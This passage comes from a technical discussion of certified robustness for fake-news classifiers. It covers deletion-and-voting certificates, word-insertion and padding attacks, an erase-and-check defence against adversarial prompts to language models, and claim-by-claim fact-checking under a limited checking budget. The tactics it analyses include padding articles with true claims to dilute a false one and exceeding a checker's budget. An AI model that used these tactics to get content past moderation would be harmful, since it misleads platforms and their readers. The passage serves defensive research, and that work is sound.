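These certificates cover any mixture of added, deleted and replaced words. Most other certificates for text, including those in *CluCERT* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026), cover only replacements, so they don't apply if even one word is inserted.

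For news, however, the certified changes cover only about 2% of an average article. The median certificate of six words is also the longest possible when the program deletes 90% of the words, as it did for LUN. The votes on at least half of those articles must therefore have been nearly unanimous, so a better classifier would hardly raise the median.

The high accuracy on LUN is also a reason for caution. A random 27 words from a 270-word article rarely preserve what the article claims, yet the classifier was right 98% of the time, so it must have relied mostly on vocabulary, subject or the publisher's style. A certificate guarantees that the classifier's label is stable, but the label may still have nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

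The certificate can even guarantee the wrong label. Adding the six words "The insider has withdrawn the figures" to the Brackwater story could make "credible" the correct label, but a classifier with a six-word certificate would have to keep "not credible".

Voting did protect against some attacks that the certificate did not cover. BAE-I, a program that inserts words, reduced ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on SatNews from 95.5% to 58.6%, but reduced the voting version's only from 93.2% to 91.7%. The time limit may explain part of this difference, because voting makes every query slower and any attack that took longer than ten minutes counted as a failure.

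Voting may do little to reduce dilution when the padding is longer than the certified length. On average, random deletion removes the same share of the story and the padding, so if the library paragraph makes up a quarter of the article, it also makes up about a quarter of the words in the copies.

### Larger certificates

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. If a 270-word article keeps 10% of its words, a 540-word one keeps 5%, so both are left with about 27. Across LUN and three other collections, the average certificate grew by more than 50% and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points compared with earlier voting methods.

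They also report that the median number of texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A six-word certificate on LUN covers about 10³⁸ texts, or roughly six orders of magnitude per word. At that rate, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to about five more words.

The builder can also require fewer votes to flag an article. If 20% of the votes are enough, deleting 90% of the words certifies a unanimously flagged article against 15 added words instead of six. On malware, a similar adjustment raised the median certificate for malicious files from 137 bytes to as many as 582 without reducing accuracy. On news, a lower threshold might flag more honest articles, and it would let an attacker get a true story flagged more easily by adding text.

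A builder could also delete whole sentences. RS-Del allows blocks to be treated as single elements, and its tests on malware included blocks of machine instructions. For a 15-sentence article, deleting 80% of the sentences would leave three on average and could certify the classification against up to three added sentences of any length. That might cover the library paragraph. But if only one sentence contains the false claim, four out of five copies would lack it, and the classifier would again have to rely on the style of the remaining sentences.

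*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes a way to detect harmful requests to language models without random votes. The method erases up to d tokens in every permitted way and flags the text if a filter flags any of the versions. If the filter would have flagged the original text, adding up to d tokens can't hide it, because one of the versions is the original.

If text can be added only at the end and d = 20, the program has to check just 21 versions, and it passed 97% of safe requests. If an attacker can scatter six words through a 300-word article, there are more than a trillion versions to check. Taking the worst result over many versions also increases false positives, just as taking the worst result over the parts of an article does.

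### Checking each claim

All of these designs can still classify an article by its style. A claim-by-claim system instead runs the fact-checking pipeline described earlier on each claim in the article and reports the worst result. One refuted claim, such as the one about lead in the Brackwater story, is enough to flag the whole article.

If the system checks each claim separately, adding true claims can't make a false one look better. The check should use only the claim, the details needed to understand it and the evidence. Otherwise the padding could distract the model, as the filler about llamas did in the experiments by Bernardelle and colleagues.

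Padding can still cause errors when claims are extracted, before any are checked. An extractor might miss one sentence about lead in a 40-sentence report on council business, or extract "it has been at forty times the limit" without identifying what "it" refers to. A missed claim is never checked against the evidence, so the worst result among the extracted claims may be "supported".

An attacker can also add more claims than a platform can check. Suppose the platform can check ten claims per article, and an attacker adds 57 true claims to a story that contains three, one of them false. If the system picks ten of the 60 at random, it has only a 17% chance of checking the false one. Ranking claims by how much they seem to need checking should help, but the attacker can fill the added claims with names and figures to try to make them rank highly too.

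The platform could prioritise claims that match the headline and increase the budget for longer articles. It could also report how many claims it did not check, so that moderators don't mistake "no false claims found" for "credible". For the Brackwater story, they would see that the system had checked only ten of the 60 claims.

Reporting the worst result has the same false positive problem as taking the highest score. If the checker wrongly refutes 2% of true claims and its errors are independent, an accurate article with 30 claims has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. Other alarms will be correct but trivial, such as one for a wrong date in an otherwise accurate report. The system therefore needs a rule for how serious an error must be before it affects the verdict on the whole article.

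It also needs a rule for claims with no evidence either way. If it treats them as suspicious, it will flag many honest local stories, but if it ignores them, new falsehoods will pass.

None of the fact-checking experiments described earlier tested this design on padded articles. A useful test would place known false claims among increasing numbers of true ones. It would record separately how often the system failed to extract the false claim, failed to select it for checking, or checked it and got the verdict wrong.
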